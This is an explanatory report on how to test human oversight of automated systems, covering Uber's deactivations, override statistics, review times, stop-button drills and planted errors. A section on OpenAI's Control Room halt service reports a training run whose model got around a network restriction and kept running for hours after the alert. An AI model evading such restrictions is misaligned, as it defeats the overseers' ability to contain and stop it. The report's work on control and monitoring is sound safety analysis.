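The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said that staff had interviewed him before closing his account, nobody disputed it, and the court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. WageIndicator's *April 2023* could mislead readers about the case, because it gives the court's criticisms of the review and then reports that every case involved meaningful human intervention. That was the 2021 finding, which the appeal court overturned for three of the drivers.

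The same protocols covered all four, so the protocols cannot have made the difference. Uber lacked evidence from individual cases, namely the reviewers' training records, their notes on each driver, and a count of flagged drivers whom the team had cleared. It could easily have kept most of this.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) says that proving from outside that a human made a decision is "almost impossible". The interview suggests that this is too strong, because the driver was there and could have denied that it took place, so Uber's account did not rest on its files alone. Operators who want to be believed should look for points in the process where someone outside the organisation sees the human at work.

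The interview is less useful as evidence of authority. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises EU guidelines on Article 22 as requiring that the person who intervenes have the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone can conduct an interview about a decision without having the power to change it. To show that the interviewer could have kept the driver's account open, Uber would also have needed further evidence, such as cases in which interviewers had done so for other drivers.

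After the appeal court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions, the company continued to argue that humans had made them. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that Uber supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the software's logic. In October 2023 the district court held that this did not comply with the order.

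In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. These were largely a different set of decisions, including temporary blocks on drivers suspected of fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in them. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal. It says that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivations.

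The two sides may be describing the same process when they talk about temporary blocks. If the software blocks a driver at once and a person reviews the case two days later, the driver has already lost two days' income, and the review could only have prevented further losses. Their accounts of permanent blocks contradict each other on facts that case records ought to settle. Uber says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. At twenty minutes a file, one assessor could read all 126 in about a week and check whether each contains a decision that a named person made before the account closed.

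### Why the number of overrides misleads

Operators often cite a count of overrides as proof that their staff do more than approve what the system proposes. Fifty overrides prove that the control existed, that some people had permission to use it, and that they used it fifty times. The count doesn't show how good the staff are at catching errors.

Suppose two of the agency's offices each process 10,000 automated decisions in a year. In each office, reviewers override 50 decisions, and a later check finds that 40 of those overrides were right. The two offices' logs are indistinguishable, even though the system made many more mistakes in the northern office, where the employers' wage data are poor.

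| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that were correct | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions by the system | 200 | 50 |
| Share of wrong decisions caught | 20% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 170 | 20 |

The last row includes the ten cases in each office where a reviewer overrode a correct decision. The override rate is 0.5 per cent in each office, but claimants in the north are left with more than eight times as many wrong decisions.

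A log of overrides cannot supply the fourth row, because an approved error looks the same in it as an approved correct decision. Someone has to re-examine a large enough random sample of the decisions that reviewers let stand. In the north, 160 of the 9,950 approved decisions are wrong, or about one in 62. An assessor who re-examines 50 of them will find no errors nearly half the time. With a sample of 300, the chance of missing every error falls below one per cent in the north, but a sample of that size in the south will contain no errors about three times in four. Planting known errors is another way to estimate the same figure.

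Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If overrides in the north halve next year, the wage data may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Setting a target for overrides makes the rate worthless as evidence, because staff can meet the target by reversing whichever decisions are easiest to reverse. A rate of zero is informative only when compared with an independent estimate of errors. If a re-examination shows that two decisions in a hundred are wrong and reviewers haven't overridden any decisions in a year, then something is stopping them, whether their screen, their workload or an instruction.

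Better case records make the count more useful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which considers systems that treat uncertain predictions differently from confident ones, recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether the design triggered an intervention, and whether and why the human agreed. The uncertainty record would let an assessor see whether the missed errors were in confident or uncertain predictions. If the system was confident in most of the 160 errors that the northern office approved, a design that sends only doubtful cases for careful review would not have sent those cases.

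It is important to ask why the human *agreed*, because many systems require a written reason only for an override. Disagreeing then takes a reviewer two minutes longer than agreeing, and the file on an approved case contains no explanation. Requiring a sentence for both decisions evens out the effort. Reviewers under pressure will soon paste a stock sentence, but an assessor can search for that.

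### Review times and the Cigna case

Review times can show that human review was only a formality, without anyone re-examining the decisions. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The system compared the code for a patient's treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and passed mismatches to Cigna's doctors to sign off as denials. According to internal records seen by ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

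At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken doctors about 100 hours in total. No one can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, let alone assess it, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the denials in batches. If the 1.2-second figure is right, it rules out individual medical review for nearly all of these claims.

Patients filed a class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna replies that journalists and lawyers have misdescribed a simple sorting tool, which matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence. It says the tool speeds up payment to doctors and denies nobody care, because the review takes place after treatment. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the suit and let others go ahead, finding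 it plausible that Cigna had read its plans in a way their wording did not allow. At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong.

Cigna's defence may justify the tool, since matching codes is mechanical and a rule that a doctor approved once may not need another look each time it applies. But the defence also implies that the doctor played a smaller part. If the match settles the claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer should defend the rule rather than say that a doctor reviewed the case. Cigna's point about timing also doesn't address the financial harm to a patient who is billed after treatment, which a doctor who read the file could have prevented.

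A short review time is strong evidence that no real review took place, but a long one is only weak evidence that it did, because the timer may run while the reviewer is doing something else. The timer may also miss work, for instance if the reviewer reads the documents in one program and records the decision in another, so an assessor should find out what starts and stops it before drawing conclusions.

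An average review time can also hide rushed reviews. The agency's reviewer needs six minutes for a case and handles 80 in an eight-hour day, so her average is the required six minutes. It would be the same if she spent nearly twelve minutes on each of 40 cases and ten seconds on each of the others. The assessor needs the individual times, and would do well to start with the shortest.

### What regulators expect the record to show

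Each of these measures bears on the phrase "meaningful human involvement", which lawmakers have left fairly open. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 attaches safeguards to significant decisions made without such involvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that the test is vague enough for a perfunctory review to pass. An organisation may avoid the safeguards by showing a reviewer some extra information, although the machine in effect still decides. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued draft guidance on automated decisions in 2026. The draft is not binding, so an organisation that wants to be safe should keep records that would satisfy a strict reading of the phrase.

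The Dutch authority that fined Uber had already published guidelines on human intervention. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, reports that human intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. The authority gives examples and questions under the headings of people, technology, design, process and governance. Judging from the Uber ruling, the relevant records would be training files for people, stored screens for technology and design, caseloads and review times for process, and a list of who may reverse a decision without permission for governance.

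The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar requirement for online platforms. When a user complains that a platform has wrongly removed a post or suspended an account, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Annual audits of the largest platforms must cover this duty. The easiest test is to sample closed complaints and check that a staff account closed each one, but this kind of evidence failed for Uber because it shows only that someone clicked, not that they made a decision. A stronger test would check what the staff member had on screen, how long she spent and what training she had. It would also compare her decisions with the system's recommendations and have a second qualified person decide some of the same complaints without seeing the recommendations or her decisions.

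The meaning of "supervision" is open to argument here. A platform might say that a team leader who looks over a dashboard of automated decisions is supervising them. That could satisfy the wording if she can see enough to spot a bad decision and can reverse it. On most days she will not reverse anything, so the proof would again have to come from records showing that she had the opportunity.

### The proof drill

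An organisation can test whether its records are adequate before anyone demands them. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on governance for large software systems, proposes regular drills. A team from several departments has a fixed time to reconstruct one recent case that an AI system influenced, working from records, in a form that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

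The file should contain an audit trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, with the time of each. It should identify the version of the system in use, its instructions and key settings, and who approved any important changes. It should also record the sources of the main inputs, who was responsible for the review, what checks took place and any changes made afterwards.

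Bouzoukas gives the example of a firm whose AI tool ranks a customer's safety complaint as low priority. When an inspector asks why, the firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart but no dated record linking the complaint, the ranking and any human review. He treats this as a sign of a weak control that the firm should repair and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. That seems right, since a reviewer may have done careful work without recording it. But any claim that she did so remains unproven, which leaves the operator in a worse position than it may realise.

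The drill tests record-keeping, and an organisation could pass it with a complete and accurate file on a decision that nobody could change. His four requirements mostly concern what happened in the case. For the drill to support a claim about intervention, the agency would add what the reviewer could see, whether the reversal button worked for her account, how many other cases she had that day and whether any instruction limited her.

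An outsider should draw the drill's cases at random, because a team choosing its own would be tempted to pick well-documented ones. Some should come from decisions in which no person intervened, because those files are the most likely to be empty. Some should also be older, perhaps from last year, to test whether the agency still has its records when a claimant's lawyer asks, as well as whether it made them.

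## Testing the stop and takeover controls

If nobody pressed the stop button during a fault, even complete records cannot show what pressing it would have done. Somebody has to use the control to find out whether it works.

### Five ways to test one button

The easiest test of the benefits agency's stop control is to check that it exists. An engineer opens the duty manager's screen, sees the button and ticks a box on a form. This catches a control that the supplier never built or that an update removed, but it misses a button that doesn't work.

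Operating the control on a test copy shows how the program responds. The agency loads an old wage file into the copy, starts a run, has someone press the button halfway through, and compares the resulting payment file with the previous week's. Without that comparison, the tester would see the program halt but miss the 1,600 suspensions already recorded. But a copy differs from the live system in ways that affect a stop. Testers often log in with administrator rights that the duty manager lacks. A copy with 500 claimants may halt within a second, while the live program, with 200,000, may take minutes to reach a point where it can safely stop.

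A test on the live system removes these doubts but can hurt real people. The agency can limit the danger by running the live program on a Wednesday for twenty invented claimants and having the duty manager stop it from her own account. A pass shows that her account has permission and that the command reaches the right server. It doesn't show what happens in a full run, or when the program is interrupted at a bad moment, such as while it is writing the bank file. To test a full run, the agency could stop the real one at ten past midnight on a payday and restart it straight away. The run takes five hours and has six available, so it can still finish on time after a half-hour delay, provided that staff have already practised the restart on the copy.

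Unlike these tests, a timed drill shows whether people can use the control in time, if the clock starts when the alert goes out and stops when the bank confirms that it holds no faulty file. If everyone knows the date in advance, the result is a best case, because the laptop is already on and the director is awake.

An unannounced drill on an ordinary shift, with whoever is on the rota, is the strongest of the five tests because it includes the delays that preparation removes. However, the organisers can stage only the faults they have thought of, and one drill covers one manager on one night. Drills can also change the behaviour they measure. A manager who has had four this year may assume that a real alert is another drill and respond slowly. When an unannounced drill fails, it may not be clear which step went wrong, so the simpler tests are still useful for finding the fault. They are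 also easy enough to repeat after every software update.

A takeover control needs a longer test than a stop, because the person must then do the system's work. On the 737 MAX, the cutout switches disconnected the motor as Boeing intended, but the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand and probably could not turn it fast enough. If the agency's staff can take over from the program and decide suspensions by hand, the test must continue until they have produced a correct payment file. It also needs a realistic caseload, since success with twenty cases is little evidence that staff could handle 4,000 in a night.

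### Emergency stops on machinery

Makers of industrial machines test stop buttons against detailed standards. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; somebody has to restart it deliberately.

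The designer also has to choose whether to cut the machine's power at once or brake under power and cut it afterwards. Braking first suits a heavy roller that would otherwise coast for a long time. Either method can be dangerous on the wrong machine, so a tester has to watch the machine come to rest with a real load.

A companion standard, ISO 13849-2, covers how to validate the safety-related parts of a control system through analysis and testing. The people who do this should be independent of the designers, though they may work for the same company. They press the stop button in each operating mode, and they also test it with deliberately created faults. For example, they might cut a wire, or hold a switch contact closed as if it had welded shut, and then press the button. In a common design, current flows through the stop circuit whenever the machine is allowed to run, so a cut wire stops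 the machine. Two separate contacts let the button work even if one sticks closed.

During a test run, the agency could use this technique by disconnecting the server that relays the stop signal. The program might halt, continue with a warning, or continue with no sign of a problem. The last outcome is the worst, because the duty manager would believe she could still stop the program.

A machine can also stop every time and still stop too late. ISO 13855 deals with this for safeguards such as light curtains, which halt a machine when a hand breaks a beam. In its basic form, the rule for how far the curtain must stand from the danger is:

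S = K × T + C

The minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard it guards is S = K × T + C, where K is the speed of the approaching hand, T is the time from the broken beam to a standstill, and C is an allowance for how far the hand can reach before the curtain detects it. At a hand speed of two metres a second, a machine that stops in 0.2 seconds needs 40 centimetres plus the allowance. If the brake wears until stopping takes 0.25 seconds, the machine needs 50 centimetres plus the allowance. A curtain installed at the original minimum distance is then too close, even though the machine still passes any test that checks only whether it stops. Engineers therefore measure the stopping time with instruments, under the worst load and speed, and repeat the measurement as the machine ages.

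An emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button, whereas a light curtain triggers a stop automatically when something breaks its beam. ISO 13850 therefore treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protective devices, not a substitute for them. A factory could not justify removing a guard by showing that its emergency stop button had been well tested. Those tests would not show that a worker whose sleeve had caught in the rollers could have reached the button.

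### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they are connected to. The requirement is in a 2017 regulation, RTS 6, which the UK kept when it left the EU. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists related duties, including a yearly self-assessment that senior managers must review, tests with each trading venue, and simulations of extreme but plausible market conditions.

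The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders, so it would not have reversed the purchases that Knight Capital's router had already made. A firm can test it by placing small live orders at prices too far from the market to execute, triggering the function and confirming with the exchange that they were cancelled. But a test on a quiet day misses the hardest case, when cancellation messages have to queue behind the many orders that the faulty algorithm is sending. RTS 6 requires firms to stress their systems with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and a firm could trigger the kill function during that test.

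Firms have some freedom in how they present all this in the yearly self-assessment. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) read the latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents of ten firms that trade with their own money. Quality had improved since its previous review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market. But some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, such as the outsourcing of computer systems. Some firms had out-of-date policies, and some tested their algorithms without a formal written procedure.

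Several of these weaknesses would matter in an emergency. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate each one, so someone who noticed a fault might not have known whom to call. At some firms, compliance staff poorly understood the order checks they were supposed to oversee.

The FCA considered it good practice for firms to have external auditors review their self-assessments, since this often produced recommendations that the firms then tracked. To encourage progress, it sometimes used attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has done something. An attestation makes managers accountable, but it is not a test. The review's published findings focus on how firms test algorithms before release and check their orders, and include no results for the kill function. An assessor relying on a firm's kill function should therefore ask when staff last triggered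 it, how long the cancellations took and whether the exchange confirmed them.

In February ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing for national supervisors because their practice had diverged on order checks, governance, testing and outsourcing. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. According to Linklaters, another law firm, ESMA asks supervisors in the briefing to check whether firms consider their use of AI in their yearly self-assessments. Until practice converges, a supervisor's acceptance of a self-assessment may be stronger evidence in one country than in another.

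### Operators as a protection layer in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries estimate the probability that an operator will fail to stop an accident. In layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the frequency of an initial failure by each safeguard's probability of failing to stop it. Suppose a cooling fault would overpressurise a vessel once in ten years. If the only safeguard is an operator who answers the alarm nine times out of ten, the vessel overpressurises about once in a hundred years.

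An operator's response to an alarm counts as a safeguard only if it meets three conditions. The alarm must call for a specific action that the plant has written down and taught. The time between the alarm and the harm must exceed the time the operator needs to respond. The plant must also keep records of alarm tests, training and drills so that an outsider can check that the operator could respond as claimed. Even when all three conditions are met, analysts usually assume that the operator fails one time in ten, while they may assume that a well-designed automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred or less.

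A stop or takeover control must be independent of whatever caused the trouble. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the control-room alarms that depended on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have cut off the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. People who did not understand the padlock's purpose had left the switch inoperable after testing it. Every control test should end with a check that the control is back in service.

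Process engineers also have a formula for how often to test equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and staff test at intervals of T, the probability that the equipment is dead when somebody needs it is approximately:

λ × T ÷ 2

If the agency's stop control fails unnoticed once every ten years on average, yearly testing leaves about a 5 per cent chance that it will not work on the night of a fault. Monthly testing reduces this to about 0.4 per cent. These figures assume that the test finds every failure, that staff repair it at once, and that failures happen at random. Software failures, however, tend to follow updates.

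### How many drills are enough

Repeated tests are even more important for people. Suppose that the agency's duty managers would fail to stop a faulty run on some fraction p of nights. Their chance of passing n independent drills in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If they have passed every drill, an assessor can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. The highest rate left is the 95 per cent upper bound:

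1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drills, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For about twenty or more drills, dividing three by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. A team that has passed ten drills may fail far less often than 26 per cent of the time, but ten drills are too few to show it, so the bound should not be read as an estimate of how often the managers fail. Even the process industry's modest credit of one failure in ten would take 29 drills without a failure to demonstrate in this way, so a plant that claims this credit after fewer drills is relying partly on engineering judgement.

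One failure in ten drills raises the bound on the failure rate from 26 to 39 per cent. With one failure, showing a rate below 5 per cent takes 93 drills instead of 59. An operator that finds and fixes the cause of a failure may reasonably start a new count, as long as it also reports the old one. But if it may discard failures because the manager was new or the network was slow, it can produce a clean record whatever the true failure rate is.

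The formula also assumes that the drills are independent, and real drills seldom are. If one manager passes ten drills in an afternoon, the agency learns almost nothing about her colleagues. Survey statisticians roughly correct for such clusters by dividing the number of drills by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of drills per manager and ρ measures how alike one manager's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different managers) to 1 (identical). If six managers take ten drills each and ρ is 0.5, their sixty drills give about as much information as eleven independent ones, and the bound rises from 5 per cent to about 24 per cent.

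Some shared conditions are harder to correct for. If every drill is on a weekday and the director is unreachable only at weekends, sixty passes are no evidence that someone could have intervened on a Saturday. No formula can correct for this, because the sample contains no weekends. The organisers can avoid the problem by drawing dates and shifts at random from the whole year, which also makes the drills harder to predict.

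### When 59 drills are impractical

At one drill a quarter, 59 drills would take almost fifteen years, during which the agency would replace the software and most of the staff. Drills are often expensive because they use the live system, so the agency can test that system separately from the people. It could schedule the software to start and stop a tiny live run every night without human help. After 299 clean nights, the bound on the machine's failure rate would be under 1 per cent. Meanwhile, the managers could practise on a copy, where a mistake does no harm, and 59 clean drills there would put the bound on the human failure rate under 5 per cent.

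The failure rate of the whole chain is at most the sum of the rates for its two parts, so it is under 6 per cent. Because each bound could be wrong one time in twenty, the agency can be only 90 per cent confident in the combined figure. The agency also needs to run a few drills on the live system, from alert to bank confirmation, because neither set of tests would detect a fault in the connection between the two parts.

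Recording how long each drill took gives more information than recording only whether it passed. If twenty minutes are available, ten drills that all finish within six minutes are better evidence than ten that finish with seconds to spare, even though every drill passes in both cases. A response-time curve can be used to estimate the failure rate from these times.

Organisations can also pool their drills. If six regional offices use the same software, alert and training, ten drills at each give sixty in total. Pooling is misleading if one office differs in a way that matters, such as requiring a director's approval, so an assessor should compare the offices' times before combining their results.

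An agency that can run only ten drills can still report that its managers passed all ten and that their failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. It can then add a safeguard that does not depend on the managers. An automatic check that misses one faulty file in twenty would reduce the combined failure rate to about 1.3 per cent, provided that the check and the managers fail independently.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

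OpenAI's *Control Room* (9 November 2026) describes a central service of the same name that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it, on the systems where OpenAI trains and evaluates its models. OpenAI repeated the figure nine days later in a wider safety statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room gives each research job an identification number when the job starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission to continue. A halt order withdraws permission, but it can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

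The design has two strengths. Because the check is in the inference engine, a halt does not depend on each research team's own code, which changes often. And if Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests, much as a cut wire stops a well-designed press. An engineer could easily test both properties by disconnecting the service from one unimportant job and seeing whether the output stops.

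OpenAI's account is good evidence that it designed a stop capability and built it into live systems, but it includes little evidence from testing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent results for performance under different conditions, or figures for how often it has stopped a job. OpenAI does run continuous checks for engines that might bypass the service. It also has its strongest models attack the barriers around its research systems, but those attacks test containment, not the ability to stop a job. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of an earlier security incident through the company's new monitors, which tested detection.

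The 35 seconds also cover only the last part of the time needed to stop a run, because they are measured from the halt order. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, its monitors flagged a training run whose model had got around a network restriction. A person acknowledged the alert about three minutes later, but according to CIOL, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically. A 35-second halt would have made almost no difference to that delay. Monitors can now send some halt orders to Control Room themselves, which could remove the delay in those cases.

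Stopping a model's output may not stop everything the model started. The research program may keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, so a test should also follow the commands the model had already issued. Tsipursky proposes such a drill for companies that let AI agents act on their networks in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. Staff give a test agent several harmless tasks, queue a notification and an account update, and withdraw the agent's permission halfway through. They then check independently that the queued actions stopped, that the agent's passwords no longer work, and that any tasks it had delegated also ended. Tests of AI agents must also check that the agent's own behaviour does not affect the stop.

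OpenAI could support its figure by publishing the times of the order and the last output for every halt in a period fixed in advance. Because a program can run such tests on small jobs all day, the company could collect 59 results in hours, and 299 with little more effort. Drills that begin with an alert and depend on staff to order the halt would take much longer, but they would cover the part of the process that failed in September.

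## Testing whether the overseer notices and acts

A reliable stop control still depends on somebody deciding to use it. The benefits agency's duty manager may pass every drill because she gets an alert about the fault, then do nothing during a real fault because her screen looks normal. The reviewer's job is harder because she gets no alert when a single suspension is wrong, so she has to find the error in the file before she can reverse it. Testing this part of oversight requires showing overseers wrong outputs and counting how many they catch.

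### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test oversight under the AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist based on Article 14 to check whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the second, an experiment, the system's overseers monitor it for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions.

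Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already know how to use them. But an agency could truthfully tick every item even if its reviewers caught nothing. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shift. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because an operator can later defend whatever it did as the best available option.

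Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they cost far more. They need people trained in psychology or a related field, and a firm conclusion often takes several studies. A result from a hospital may not hold in a benefits office. It is also unclear how often the experiments should be repeated.

They see combining checklists and experiments as the obvious solution, with an experiment wherever the checklist result is not clear enough. That saves money, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Uber's written procedure for fraud reviews would have done well on a checklist, yet the Amsterdam appeal court found no proof that the reviews were more than symbolic. It is better to use the checklist to fail organizations early. An agency without a working reversal button needs no experiment, but one that passes every item still does, at least if its errors can seriously hurt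 someone.

### Usability validation of medical devices

Medical-device regulation shows that an experiment can be small enough for regulators to require routinely. In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of devices such as infusion pumps to test them on users before sale. The maker first lists the critical tasks, which could seriously harm someone if done wrongly or skipped. It then recruits at least fifteen people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients who treat themselves at home. Participants use the finished design in realistic surroundings, without coaching and with no more training than real users would get. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants what went wrong.

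The FDA sets no pass mark. For each serious mistake, the maker has to find the cause and either improve the design and test it again or explain why no further change would reduce the risk. A test with fifteen people usually exposes common problems, since a problem that affects a tenth of users has a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once. But fifteen people are too few to measure a failure rate, because the true rate could still be 18 per cent if none of them made a mistake.

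AI regulators could borrow most of this. At the benefits agency, a critical task would be to notice a doubled wage and reverse the suspension, and fifteen reviewers could each attempt it within a day. But if every file contained an error, a reviewer could get the best score by reversing every suspension. The test therefore needs to include correct suspensions too, and to score reviewers on both kinds of file.

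### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions that people make on imperfect evidence, to oversight. The signal is an error in the system's output. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, letting it through is a miss, and objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs the overseer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs she objects to.

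These two rates reveal two different things about her. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias, written c, is how much evidence she wants before she objects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means the overseer is guessing. A negative c means she objects readily, and a positive c means she is reluctant to object.

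Suppose three of the agency's reviewers each check the same 100 test files, 50 with a wrong suspension and 50 with a correct one.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions reversed (hits) | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct suspensions reversed (false alarms) | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
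| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Ana is no better than Ben at telling a wrong suspension from a correct one. She has more hits than Ben, and as many as Cleo, because she reverses more suspensions of both kinds. If a manager told Ben to be more suspicious, he might end up with Ana's results, but to match Cleo he would need better information, more training or more time. Ana and Ben each decide 70 out of 100 files correctly, so an accuracy score would not distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises the usual measures of human-AI decisions because they can miss a change in people's threshold caused by the design of the interface.

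False alarms matter more in live work, where most outputs are correct. Among 1,000 suspensions of which 20 are wrong, Ana would rightly reverse 16 and wrongly reverse 392, while Ben would rightly reverse 12 and wrongly reverse 196. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Whether Ana's oversight meets that standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The agency can usually recover a week's overpayment, but a claimant who loses a flat may not get it back, so the agency might reasonably prefer Ana's threshold to Ben's.

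Signal detection is harder to apply to unfair outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs the overseer should have caught.

### Planting errors at the benefits agency

The agency cannot calculate a hit rate from a count of overrides alone, because it also has to know which suspensions were wrong. It can plant errors of its own, known as seeded errors, so that it knows which cases are wrong.

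The test begins with a list of faults that have happened or plausibly could, such as a duplicated wage entry or a wage that belongs to somebody with the same name. For each fault, staff create a file for an invented claimant. A colleague then confirms that the suspension is wrong and that the reviewer's screen shows enough to reveal it. Without that check, a reviewer might miss the fault only because nobody could have noticed it.

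The software adds these files to the reviewers' queues at random times, along with some invented files in which the suspension is correct. Reviewers know that the agency does this but not which files are invented. Someone outside the review team keeps the list and records what each reviewer decided and how long it took. After each decision, the software tells the reviewer that the file was a test and keeps the decision out of the payment record.

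Suppose the agency plants 50 wrong suspensions and its reviewers reverse 30 of them, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 72 per cent, so the true rate may be below half and the agency cannot claim that its reviewers catch most errors. At those rates, if the system wrongly suspends 200 people a year, reviewers would miss between about 56 and 108 of them. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take around 370 planted errors.

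The average can also hide a large difference between kinds of error. Reviewers might catch 28 of 30 duplicated wages but only 2 of 20 wages that belonged to a namesake, which is 60 per cent overall. The agency would then have good evidence that a reviewer who opened the file would have seen the problem in an incident involving duplicated wages, but almost none for an incident involving a mix-up of names.

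The agency should also ask reviewers why they let errors through. A reviewer may have seen the doubled wage but left the suspension in place because her team leader had forbidden reversals. This counts as a miss, but training her to look more carefully would not prevent it.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added a picture. If it had, she examines the image again with the picture removed; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

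In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of such data from one European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. On average, a screener had to see about 125 planted images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, and 214 for 0.8, which Buser and colleagues recommend when the score can affect somebody's job. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than from chance, such as who happened to get the easy pictures.

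By the same formula, 50 images per person would give a reliability of just under 0.5. If the agency's reviewers vary as much as the screeners did, about half of the variation in their scores on 50 planted errors would be due to chance. The agency could use the pooled result to judge the review as a whole, but it should not discipline anybody over an individual score.

The planted images also became less informative over the four years. The average hit rate rose, so screeners' scores bunched near the top, and in the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

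The scores were checked against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 per cent. Those with better scores on planted images also did better in the covert tests, and a rise of one standard deviation in the score increased the odds of catching the item by nearly half. An airport can therefore use planted images to compare screeners or follow a trend. But hit rates were higher for planted images than for covert items, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

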